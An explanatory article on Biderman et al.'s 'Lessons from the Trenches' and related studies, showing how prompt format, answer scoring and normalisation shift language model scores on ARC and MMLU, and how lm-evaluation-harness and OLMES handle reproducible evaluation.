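# How small evaluation choices change language model benchmark scores: "Lessons from the Trenches" (Biderman et al., 2024)

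## How a language model gets a benchmark score

Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Developers publish benchmark scores when they announce new models, and other people use those scores to choose a model to build on or to judge whether a training method works. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model gets right. It depends on the model, but also on how the evaluator words the prompt (the exact text the model receives), how many solved examples the prompt contains, and what the evaluator accepts as an answer.

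*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman et al., 2024) examines how much these choices matter. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the open model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in one question format and 26.5% in another. Blind guessing would score about 25%.

Lead authors Stella Biderman, Hailey Schoelkopf and Lintang Sutawika wrote the paper at EleutherAI, a non-profit lab that builds and studies open language models, with more than two dozen co-authors from universities and companies. They drew on three years of evaluating models, during which they often struggled to reproduce other papers' results. EleutherAI has also maintained lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval), an open-source library for running many benchmarks on many models, since 2021. The paper went online on 23 May 2024, and a second version followed on 29 May. A third version substantially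 revised the text and contains the ARC-Easy result.

Two benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, recur in the paper. ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) contains science questions from standardised school tests, with 2,376 test questions in its Easy part and 1,172 in its Challenge part. MMLU has 14,042 test questions across 57 subjects. Nearly all the questions in both benchmarks have four answer options.

### From next-token probabilities to an answer

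A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To produce text, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. But an evaluator can also use the probabilities directly, without letting the model write anything. If *x* is the prompt and *y* is a candidate answer made of *m* tokens, the log-likelihood of the answer is

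$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability of one answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the model assigns the first a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.2 given the first. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.1 and a log-likelihood of −2.30. Log-likelihoods are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely answer.

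In log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator computes this number for every option and takes the option with the highest as the model's answer. This takes little compute because a model predicts every position of a text in a single pass. The evaluator can attach an option to the prompt, run the model once and read off the probabilities. A question with four options needs at most four passes, and fewer if some options are only one token long.

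In the last step, each answer is scored as either right or wrong. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out that a model's probability for the correct option can rise steadily during training, but its accuracy doesn't improve until that option overtakes the others. This scoring also makes results sensitive to small changes when two options are nearly tied. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) warn in *OLMES*, an evaluation standard from the Allen Institute for AI, that even the type of graphics processor can change the answer in such cases.

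### Three formats for one question

Gu and colleagues reproduce an ARC-Easy question about what the Earth's core mainly consists of, with the answer choices basalt, iron, magma and quartz. An evaluator can present this question to a model in at least three ways.

| Format | What the prompt contains | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question, then "Answer:" | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz" |
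| Letter | The question, the four options with the letters A to D, then "Answer:" | "A", "B", "C", "D" |
| Hybrid | The same as in the letter format | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz" |

The cloze format suits a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) adopted the format because GPT-3 performed much better with it. The weakness of the cloze format is that the prompt omits the alternatives, so an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense as a continuation. The letter format resembles an ordinary exam, and "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", which introduced MMLU, used it from the start. But the letter format also requires the model to connect "iron" with the letter B and then predict the letter. A model could have learned what the core consists of and still fail at that. The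 hybrid format shows the options but scores the full answer text.

Each format also involves smaller decisions. For most models, a "B" at the beginning of a line and a "B" after a space are different tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each letter in the list of options, so that each listed letter is the same token as the one the model must predict. A reader cannot tell from a results table whether an evaluator did this.

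### Correcting for the length of an answer

When evaluators score full answer texts, as in the cloze and hybrid formats, raw log-likelihoods favour short answers because each additional token adds a negative number to the sum. To counter this, evaluators may normalise the log-likelihood by dividing it by the answer's length in tokens, bytes or characters. Another form of normalisation, mutual information, subtracts the log-likelihood that the same answer receives when a neutral prompt such as "Answer:" replaces the question.

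In an invented example, the question is what pulls a dropped ball to the ground, and two of the options are "wind" and "the Earth's gravity". The model gives "wind", which is one token, a probability of 0.05. The correct answer has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.0324. Without the question, the model gives "wind" a probability of 0.001 and "the Earth's gravity" a probability of 0.00001.

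| Scoring | "wind" | "the Earth's gravity" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −3.00 | −3.43 | "wind" |
| Per token | −3.00 | −0.86 | "the Earth's gravity" |
| Per character | −0.75 | −0.18 | "the Earth's gravity" |
| Mutual information | 3.91 | 8.08 | "the Earth's gravity" |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row, but its answer is wrong only under the raw score. Normalised scores are not always fairer, though. An average per token can unduly favour a long answer full of predictable tokens, and correcting for length can have unintended effects. Gu and colleagues found that some models did slightly better on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, with per-character scoring because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

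Per-token scores also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Two models that assign identical probabilities to every possible text can still receive different per-token scores, so lm-eval reports a per-byte score instead, according to EleutherAI's blog post *multiple choice normalization*. Mutual information addresses a different problem, which *Surface Form Competition* (2021) illustrates with "computer" and "PC". Both may be correct, but they share a limited amount of probability, so if only one is listed as an option, the probability given to the other lowers its score. Subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question compensates for wording that is unlikely to begin with, but requires an extra run of the model.

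No variant is best on every benchmark. When Gu and colleagues compared four of them on 15 base models, per-character scoring gave every model its best result on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, while mutual information did so on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. The GPT-3 team normalised per token on most tasks but used mutual information on ARC and two others, and EleutherAI could find no justification for the exception other than that it improved performance.

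### When the model writes its answer

In generative scoring, the model writes text until it reaches a stopping point, and the evaluator marks what it wrote. This is closer to how people use chatbots. It also adds settings, such as how much randomness the software allows when it picks each token, and it requires answer extraction rules, which find the final answer in the text. If the rule looks for a letter after the words "the answer is", a model that writes "Iron, so option B" gets no credit, although it is right. Rules written for one model may penalise all the others. Biderman and colleagues caution that without the extraction code and the model's outputs, a reader can hardly tell whether a model got the answer wrong or only failed to follow the expected format.

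Log-likelihood scoring avoids answer extraction and works for small or base models that cannot yet write a usable answer. But it is unavailable for many commercial models because it needs the model's probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, and companies that sell access over the internet often withhold them. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language documentation page, lists the log-probability field as always empty in the company's OpenAI-compatible interface. The lm-evaluation-harness documentation page *api model* states that multiple-choice tasks such as MMLU do not run through chat interfaces when they rely on log-likelihoods.

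A single study can use different scoring methods for different models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher-level mathematics with three options per question, used log-likelihood scoring for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and generative scoring for closed models, whose probabilities the researchers could not obtain. Part of any gap between an open and a closed model in such a comparison may come from the scoring method.

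### The Key Problem

The trouble with extraction comes from what Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. People can express one idea in many different words, and a fair marker would have to recognise all of them. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being evaluated.

Marking by human experts is too expensive for smaller organisations and does not scale to thousands of questions for every new model. People are also not always reliable, especially on complex judgements such as whether a long answer is factually accurate.

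Automatic marking is cheaper than human marking. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a model's answer shares with a reference answer. In principle anyone can reproduce the count, but a correct answer in unexpected words scores badly. More recently, evaluators have used language models as judges to decide whether another model's answer is correct. Model judges handle paraphrase better, but they have known flaws, and the result also depends on the judge and its prompt.

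The remaining option is to restrict the possible answers, usually through multiple choice. This makes marking trivial, which partly explains why so many benchmarks use it, but it gives no direct evidence of whether the model could have produced the answer unaided. The Key Problem is less severe in mathematics and programming, because a program can check a numerical result or run the code against tests, though such tests can miss unusual cases.

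### What a confidence interval covers

Biderman and colleagues report their scores with 95% confidence intervals. A benchmark contains only some of the questions its creators could have asked, and a different selection would have produced a slightly different score. The interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers drew many new sets of similar questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

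For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is roughly the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. A model that gets half of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions right has a score of 50% plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. On MMLU, which has twelve times as many questions, the margin is 0.8 points.

GPT-NeoX-20B's two ARC-Easy scores differ by 46 points, and each has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so chance in the selection of questions cannot explain the gap. Neither confidence interval reflects this gap, because each is calculated with the prompt and scoring method held fixed. A reader who sees only one score could easily mistake its narrow margin for a sign that the measurement is dependable.

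### How the details get lost

Many popular benchmarks have no authoritative prompt, which "Lessons from the Trenches" attributes partly to their age. Their creators didn't specify one because the benchmarks predate the current way of using language models. ARC dates from 2018, two years before GPT-3 made prompting common, and many benchmarks of that generation assumed that researchers would first train a model on a supplied set of examples. Among the well-known benchmarks on the paper's timeline, only MMLU and MATH, a set of mathematics problems, are still commonly run as their original papers describe.

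Each team then adapts the benchmark to its own software, which introduces small differences. A published prompt may not show these differences, because authors often tidy up prompts for readers, and the tidied versions no longer match what the code sent to the model. A later paper that adopts the same setup will also lack any details the earlier paper left out.

Gu and colleagues found different published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Meta's own paper reported 45.9%, using the cloze format without solved examples. Meta's later documentation for Llama 3 reported 53.7%, using the letter format with 25 solved examples. The paper on the rival model Mistral 7B reported 43.2% but leaves its format and normalisation unclear.

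Rerunning the older model under the new conditions would settle such discrepancies, but that is not always possible. Some companies have published scores for models they never released, and others later withdraw their models. Biderman and colleagues estimate that at least hundreds of studies became impossible to reproduce when OpenAI retired its code-davinci-002 model in January 2024.

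## The same multiple-choice questions scored in different ways

Biderman and colleagues measured how format affected the scores of five base models from 2022 and 2023. They ran ARC-Challenge in the cloze and letter formats, and MMLU in the hybrid and letter formats, with no solved examples in the prompt. Earlier papers had used each of these set-ups. They scored all runs by raw log-likelihood in version 0.4.2 of lm-eval, where changing the format required editing two lines of a configuration file. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 95% confidence intervals.

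| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, letter | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 ± 2.78 | 26.6 ± 2.53 | 27.6 ± 0.74 | 24.5 ± 0.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 ± 2.84 | 42.8 ± 2.83 | 39.8 ± 0.79 | 41.3 ± 0.80 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 ± 2.81 | 25.9 ± 2.51 | 29.1 ± 0.75 | 25.4 ± 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 ± 2.86 | 72.4 ± 2.56 | 48.3 ± 0.80 | 58.6 ± 0.77 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 ± 2.84 | 81.3 ± 2.23 | 59.7 ± 0.77 | 67.1 ± 0.72 |

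On ARC-Challenge, the letter format raised Mixtral-8x7B's score by 24.6 points and lowered Falcon-7B's by 14.3 points. It made almost no difference to Llama-2-7B's score.

Sampling error cannot account for changes of this size. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so the margin for Mixtral's 81.3% is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.813 \times 0.187}{1172}} = 0.0223$$

or 2.23 points, as in the table. Its cloze score has a margin of 2.84 points. Even if the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the margin on the difference between them would be about 3.6 points, a seventh of the gap. They actually come from the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard selection would have affected both.

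The ARC comparison changes two things at once: whether the model sees the options, and whether the evaluator scores the answer's letter or its text. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) separates the two by running ARC-Challenge in all three formats, including the hybrid, which shows the options but scores the text. Mistral-7B scored 53.6% in cloze format, 52.6% in hybrid and 74.8% in letter format. Seeing the options did not help it, and the whole gain came from scoring the letter. Yi-34B, a larger model from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 61.5%, 83.0% and 90.7%, so most of its gain came from seeing the options.

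### Why weak models fall to chance

In the letter format, GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B scored about 25% on both benchmarks, which is what guessing would give. Biderman and colleagues read GPT-NeoX-20B's responses to such prompts and concluded that it was failing to follow the task and its output format. Log-likelihood scoring hides this kind of failure because one of the four letters always has the highest probability, so the evaluator records an answer even if the letter has nothing to do with the question. For example, a model that always rates A highest will be right whenever the answer is A.

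The same failure explains why GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze format but 26.5% in the letter format. The model could not have reached 72.4% without having learned some school science.

EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, a text collection it had assembled. Biderman and colleagues write that if the GPT-3 paper had made the letter format standard instead of cloze, they might well have decided that "our dataset was garbage" and spent a great deal of staff and computer time debugging the wrong problem.

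Evaluators normally run MMLU in the letter format. When Gu and colleagues ran it with five solved examples, Falcon-7B scored 28.0% in the letter format and 42.1% in the cloze format. Someone who saw only the letter-format score would think the model had learned almost nothing about the benchmark's 57 subjects.

Solved examples in the prompt do not fix the problem, although they show the model what an answer looks like. With five examples, Falcon-7B still scored 25.3% on ARC-Easy in the letter format, compared with 80.6% in the cloze format. More training can fix the problem, as Gu and colleagues found when they tracked OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU during training. Its letter-format score stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion tokens, so a developer who checked only that format would have seen no progress during that time. The score then rose above the cloze score, which levelled off.

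### Does the order of the models change?

Biderman and colleagues also claim that the choice of prompt affects model rankings. Their table provides little support for this when every model gets the same format. The five models rank in the same order in both formats on MMLU, and only the bottom two swap places on ARC-Challenge. There, Falcon-7B leads GPT-NeoX-20B by 2.2 points in the cloze format and trails it by 0.7 in the letter format, but both differences are within the margin of error.

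The scoring format does change the gap between models. Mistral-7B beats Llama-2-7B by 6.6 points in one format and 29.6 in the other. Comparing scores from papers that used different formats can also reverse a ranking. Mixtral beats Mistral-7B in every column of the table, but Mistral-7B's letter score on ARC-Challenge (72.4%) is far above Mixtral's cloze score (56.7%).

In *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, a 2023 discussion thread on the website of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, one user defended benchmarks as they are by arguing that absolute scores hardly matter. Every model on a leaderboard gets the same prompt, the user reasoned, so the scores should still show the models' relative quality. A developer of lm-eval agreed that the set-up should make no difference, and added that if it did, this would be "a condemnation of our eval benchmarks".

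### Three programs for MMLU

The thread concerned the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, which ran on lm-eval. Users had noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* investigated by running eight models through three programs: the code of MMLU's creators at Berkeley, Stanford's evaluation suite HELM, and the January 2023 version of lm-eval. All three put five solved examples in the prompt but differed in other respects.

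| | Original code | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line naming the subject | Yes | Yes, with an extra space | No |
| Label before the question | None | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | None | None | "Choices:" |
| Condition for a correct answer | The right letter is the most probable of the four | The right letter is the model's most probable output of any kind | The right full answer is the most probable of the four |

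HELM's rule is stricter than the original code's. If the model's most probable next token is an unrelated word, HELM marks the answer wrong, while the original code compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
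| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The defence fails here because the top rank changes even though every model in a column was scored the same way. LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original code and trails it by 3.9 with the old lm-eval. Each score has a margin of about 0.8 points, so both differences are real. Further down, LLaMA-7B's lead of almost ten points over Falcon-7B disappears.

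Hugging Face describes LLaMA-65B's drop in score as a "30% difference". The drop is about 15 percentage points, or 30% of the lower score.

HELM's scores are within 2.4 points of the original code's for every model, despite the extra label and the stricter rule. The large differences all involve lm-eval, which changed both the prompt and the text it scored. The scored text is the more likely cause, because in "Lessons from the Trenches" (Biderman et al., 2024), Mistral-7B's MMLU score differed by 10.3 points between the letter and hybrid formats, which had identical prompts.

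The sources disagree on what the old lm-eval scored. Hugging Face reports that it scored the letter and the answer together, as in "C. The second pharyngeal arch". "Lessons from the Trenches" says that versions before 0.4.0 scored the answer text without the letter, which is the hybrid format. The developer's example in the discussion thread fits the second account, because the target was "4" for a question whose correct option is "B. 4".

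The second account is more plausible because it comes from people who maintained the code and fits the scores better. If the options were in the prompt, a model that had already produced "C." would only need to copy the rest of the line, so each further word would have a probability close to one. The letter's probability would then almost entirely determine which option was selected, at least without length normalisation, and LLaMA-65B should have scored about as well as it did with the original code.

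A volunteer then rewrote lm-eval's MMLU task to match the original. LLaMA-13B's score rose from 37.7% to 46.9%, and Hugging Face began to rerun the whole leaderboard. Scores still depended on the maximum prompt length. The person who had implemented MMLU for Meta's LLaMA paper explained in the thread that five solved examples sometimes made the prompt too long, and the software then cut off its beginning.

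### Rank shifts among eleven models

Alzahrani and colleagues studied rankings more systematically by testing eleven 2023 models, from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Phi families, on more than 20 variants of MMLU. They reported that models moved by up to eight places in the rankings.

The eight-place move came from an artificial test in which the researchers rearranged the options so that the correct answer was always B. Llama2-7b-chat rose from 46.4% to 69.4%, and from tenth place to second. Llama2-7b, which ranked last of the eleven models in the ordinary test, moved even further when the correct answer was always A, scoring 66.4% and tying with Yi-34B for first. It scored 23.4% when the correct answer was always D.

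These shifts show how much of a letter-format score can come from a model's tendency to pick a particular letter. The tendency was much weaker in other models, such as Yi-6B, whose score stayed between 58.6% and 64.4% wherever the correct answers were. No real benchmark puts all its correct answers in one place, so the shifts are weak evidence of how far a published ranking might be off.

Changing the format is a more realistic test because evaluators do choose between formats. The eleven models form 55 pairs, and one can count how many keep their order when the format changes.

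| Change of format | Pairs that keep their order |
|---|---|
| MMLU, letter to cloze | 42 of 55 |
| MMLU, letter to hybrid | 47 of 55 |
| ARC-Challenge, cloze to letter | 51 of 55 |

On MMLU, switching from the letter format to cloze moved Yi-6B from third place to eighth, while Yi-34B stayed first. The models' scores ranged from 41.8% to 73.4% in the letter format but only from 40.4% to 49.3% in cloze, so a small difference in score could lower a model's rank by several places.

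Randomly shuffling the options lowered all eleven MMLU scores by 1.3 to 9.7 points. Part of the drop may come from options such as "Both A and B", which stop making sense when the other options move. Alzahrani and colleagues removed such cross-references in only three subjects. The order of the models changed in those subjects too, but together they have about 300 questions, too few to rank models that score within a few points of one another.

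For the models tested, small changes in the prompt's wording affected scores far less than the choice of what to score. When the researchers deleted the subject's name from the instructions, or ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", no model's score without solved examples changed by more than 1.4 points. Gu and colleagues got similar results when they changed punctuation, line breaks and solved examples for five models on three other benchmarks. The largest change was 2.8 points, on a benchmark with only 500 questions. Both groups used natural-looking prompts, so odder wording could still have a larger effect.

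Alzahrani and colleagues recommend the hybrid format as a compromise because it reduces models' bias towards particular answer letters, though they concede that it does not make rankings fully robust. The format also lowered every model's MMLU score, in most cases by more than eight points.

### Published scores side by side

Readers can rarely run such tests, so they usually compare numbers from different publications. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores to see what these readers would find. The table below gives part of their collection, with their own measurements in the last row.

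| Source | Format | Solved examples | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Cloze | 25 | 60.0% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| Llama 2 paper | Cloze | 0 | – | 49.4% | – |
| Mistral 7B paper | Unclear, probably cloze | 0 | 55.5% | 48.8% | – |
| Falcon paper | Cloze | 0 | 54.9% | 49.4% | – |
| Llama 3 documentation | Letter | 25 | – | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| Gu and colleagues | Letter | 5 | 78.6% | 67.3% | 79.3% |

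On the leaderboard, Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B have about the same score. In Meta's documentation for Llama 3, the newer model is 11 points ahead. Both evaluations included 25 solved examples, so both sets of results would be called "25-shot ARC-Challenge". Someone who took the older model's score from Meta and the newer model's from the leaderboard would find the older model ahead by seven points.

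Gu and colleagues consider the letter format the better measure for models that can handle it, because cloze scores level off for the strongest models. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% in cloze. But Llama 2 13B probably could not fully handle letters. In the test by Alzahrani and colleagues, it scored 35.8% on MMLU when every correct answer was at A and 68.7% when they were all at C. Some of the 11 points may therefore reflect trouble with the format rather than weakness in science.

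Biderman and colleagues measured ARC scores in both letter and cloze formats. The published 25-shot results for Mixtral and Llama 2 70B resembled only their letter scores, so they suspected that Mistral AI and Meta had used the letter format without documenting it. The table suggests that only some publications did so. Mistral AI first reported 55.5% for Mistral-7B, which is much closer to the 50.1% that Biderman and colleagues measured in cloze format than to the 72.4% they measured with letters.

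A published MMLU score can also depend on how the evaluator averages the results. One method takes the share of all questions that the model gets right. Another computes a score for each subject and averages those, so that small subjects count as much as large ones. Biderman and colleagues consider the first method correct because the original code uses it, and warn that the choice shifts results by several percentage points. Gu and colleagues prefer the second, as Meta did for Llama 3, because it better reflects the range of subjects. Gu and colleagues computed both averages for 15 models and found much smaller differences of at most 1.6 points, though that maximum is still twice the margin of sampling error on MMLU.

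In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) reran the benchmark on 25 models and got scores that differed from the developers' reported scores by up to 5.0 points. All eight closed models scored lower in the rerun, by 1.4 to 5.0 points, while 16 of the 17 open models scored within two points of their reported results. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 was 0.9 points above the open model Mixtral 8x22B in the reported scores but 4.3 points below it in the rerun.

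The pattern has possible explanations other than companies making their closed models look better than they are. Anthropic's interface rejected the standard prompt for Claude 2 models, so Mai and Liang had to rewrite it as a dialogue. Claude 3 models answered in whole sentences until the prompt told them to give a single letter. The developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had tested internal versions that outsiders could not run.

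Mai and Liang also point out that Google mixed methods when it announced its model Gemini Ultra, listing an MMLU score of 90.0% next to 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's score came from a more elaborate procedure in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, while GPT-4's came from an ordinary prompt with five solved examples. With that kind of prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

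## What lm-evaluation-harness fixes and what it cannot

Many conflicting scores come from settings that evaluators never published. lm-eval stores those settings in a text file that anyone can read and run, so others can repeat a score, but the score can still be wrong. For example, lm-eval's scores for the DROP benchmark on the Open LLM Leaderboard were repeatable but badly wrong.

### From a task file to a score

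Each benchmark in lm-eval has a task file, which is usually a short list of settings. It names the dataset and the metric, gives a template for turning a question into a prompt, and defines the possible answers and the correct one. It also has a version number, which contributors must raise after any breaking change, according to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*.

The library uses this file to build requests to the model. Biderman and colleagues describe three types of request: one for log-likelihood scoring, one for generative scoring, and one for perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a whole text. The library sends text and receives text or probabilities, so the same task file works for models that split text into tokens differently.

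Filters then process the response before scoring. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* explains that a filter can strip spaces, use a text pattern to search for an answer, or take a majority vote over several responses. An evaluator can apply a strict filter and a looser one to the same responses. If the looser one gives a much higher score, many answers were probably right but in the wrong format. EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* lists one option that saves every input and output and another that runs only a few questions as a trial.

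Biderman and colleagues published the task files for their format comparison. For ARC, the cloze and letter files differ in the task's name and two settings.

| Setting | Cloze | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| `doc_to_text`: the prompt | "Question:", the question, "Answer:" | The question, the lettered options, "Answer:" |
| `doc_to_choice`: what the library scores | The text of each option | The letter of each option |

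Switching MMLU from the letter format to the hybrid format takes a one-line change that replaces the four letters with the texts of the options. The files also show that the letter version of ARC drops the label "Question:", a difference that the paper's results table leaves out.

### Releases in 2025 and 2026

Version 0.4.13 of lm-evaluation-harness came out on 31 August 2026. According to EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, the library includes more than 60 standard benchmarks. EleutherAI has released a preview of version 0.5, in which users can switch formats without editing a file, for example by typing `arc_easy@cloze` to run ARC-Easy in the cloze format. EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* lists four built-in formats: letter, cloze, and two in which the model writes its answer. Users can still override the instruction, the labels and the separators, so the name of a format does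 not fully identify the prompt.

Recent releases also handle reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. An extraction rule applied to the whole text might pick up a discarded number from the reasoning instead of the final answer. The notes for an August 2025 release, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025), describe a setting that removes the reasoning before scoring. The evaluator specifies the marker that ends the reasoning.

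Log-likelihood scoring does not suit models that reason before answering, because it measures the answer's probability directly after the prompt, before any reasoning. Since May 2026, lm-eval has blocked the use of this scoring with a model's thinking mode. Such runs previously failed silently, according to the *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* notes for version 0.4.12 (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026).

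The same release corrected several task files. The code for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had been corrupting answers that contained brackets. The prompt for RACE, a reading test, had left out the body of the question. Anyone who ran the old files would have reproduced these errors exactly, so reports should give the library's version number with each score. The software that runs the model can also affect results. EleutherAI treats Hugging Face's software as the reference and warns that vLLM, a fast alternative, occasionally gives different outputs.

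### What the paper recommends

Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to publish their full evaluation code, or at least their exact prompts, which help a great deal but are not enough to make a result reproducible. They ask researchers not to tune prompts to favour one model, and to disclose how much they experimented with the wording. They also ask for the model's outputs, so that others can try a different marking rule without paying to run the model again, and can still check the results after a company has withdrawn the model.

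"Lessons from the Trenches" advises against copying scores from other publications unless the same code produced them. If copying is unavoidable, the table should clearly mark the copied scores. The paper also recommends reading a small batch of outputs before a large run, because bugs are easy to introduce and may not be visible from the score alone. It also recommends reporting uncertainty and testing whether differences are statistically significant.

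The library makes most of this easier, but it cannot make anyone publish the results or read the outputs.

### Reruns, questions and prompts

A model that picks its words partly at random can get a different score when it answers the same questions again. A different set of questions or a different prompt would also change the score. An error bar may account for only one of these three sources of variation.

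To show how scores vary between runs, Biderman and colleagues use data from a 2024 blog post by Lukošiūtė, who tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on GPQA. One plot shows each model's score from a single run, and another shows 95% confidence intervals from ten runs. The two plots lead to very different conclusions about which models are better.

Repeating a run does not show how much the score depends on the choice of questions, though. Suppose two models each score about 50% on a benchmark of 200 questions. Model A always gets the same 100 questions right, while Model B has a 50% chance of getting each question right.

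| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% range across reruns | No variation | ±6.9 points |
| Margin calculated from the questions in one run | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |

Ten runs of model A would all give the same score, but a new set of questions could still change that score by several points. Averaging ten runs of model B would reduce the margin to about 2.2 points.

By default, lm-eval reports an error calculated from the questions. Biderman and colleagues describe it as a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the scored questions, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies. The code in EleutherAI's *Metrics* uses the usual standard-error formula for simple averages such as accuracy and a bootstrap for other metrics. Both methods estimate how much the score would change with new questions of the same kind. If the model's answers involve chance,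 the estimate includes that randomness too, but the evaluator cannot tell how much of the error comes from it. This is why model A and model B get the same error.

EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* explains that if the model answers each question several times, lm-eval scores only the first answer unless the user specifies another method, such as taking an average. An evaluator who wants to measure variation across reruns must therefore change the settings.

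Neither method covers variation across prompts, which caused the largest differences in the ARC and MMLU comparisons. The library can run many prompts for one task and show the spread of scores, using tools that came out of the BigScience research collaboration. But the spread depends on which prompts the user chooses.

### Whose conventions become the default

Many users never change a task file, so the defaults matter. The lm-eval developers generally choose them by working down this list:

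1. the procedure that people who train language models widely agree on;
2. a clear official implementation of the benchmark;
3. the procedure that people who evaluate models widely agree on;
4. the developers' own preference among the common procedures, with priority for those in papers by model trainers.

Biderman and colleagues give four reasons for putting model trainers first. Trainers are harder to persuade to change their practices than people who mainly evaluate models. Many do not let outsiders use their models in the form they reported on, so other researchers have to copy the trainers' procedure to get comparable scores. Trainers also tend to know more about how to test the newest models, partly because they have access first. And they are so influential that many users will follow them anyway.

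Only the argument about trainers' knowledge is a reason to think that their procedures measure ability better. The other three are about comparability and influence. The same paper warns that evaluations "are not just scorecards: they are advertisements", and that developers face pressure to choose flattering tasks and prompts. The list therefore gives the most weight to the choices of the people with the strongest interest in high scores.

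Requiring wide agreement offers some protection, because competing companies have little reason to adopt a format that favours only one of them. But they could still agree on a format that favours all their new models over older ones. The letter format raised Mixtral-8x7B's ARC-Challenge score and lowered Falcon-7B's, so a general switch from cloze to letters would make progress look faster.

EleutherAI's best argument for the list is that people will compare scores from different papers whatever it advises, and matching the usual procedure reduces the harm. That is a good reason to have a default, but someone who wants to check a company's claims independently should also run a format the company did not choose, which may require changing only one line.

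EleutherAI calls the list "guidelines and not rules", and it has not always followed the order. The library originally gave priority to the GPT-3 paper because its first purpose was to compare results with that paper's. In the files Biderman and colleagues published, the plain task name `arc_easy` still selects GPT-3's cloze format.

### OLMES, a standard with reasons

While lm-eval can run any benchmark in any format, in OLMES, the Allen Institute's standard, Gu and colleagues fix every setting for ten multiple-choice benchmarks and explain each choice. They selected five solved examples per benchmark by hand and balanced the correct answers, to avoid a prompt in which, say, four of the five answers are A. They also compared normalisation methods to choose one for each benchmark. For most benchmarks with more than 1,500 questions, they test a fixed random sample of 1,000 to save computing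 time. At a score of 50%, the margin of error for that sample is 3.1 points, but Gu and colleagues argue that other sources of variation, such as prompt formatting, generally matter more.

OLMES runs both the cloze and the letter format and keeps the better score. This avoids penalising a model that has not yet learned to answer with letters. In the Allen Institute's *OLMoE* (2024), the model's letter-format score on MMLU began to rise only after about one trillion tokens of training.

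If both formats measure a model equally well, keeping the better score lets luck inflate the result slightly. On ARC-Challenge, this could raise the score by at most about 0.8 points on average if the two formats' errors were independent. The effect is smaller in practice because both formats use the same questions.

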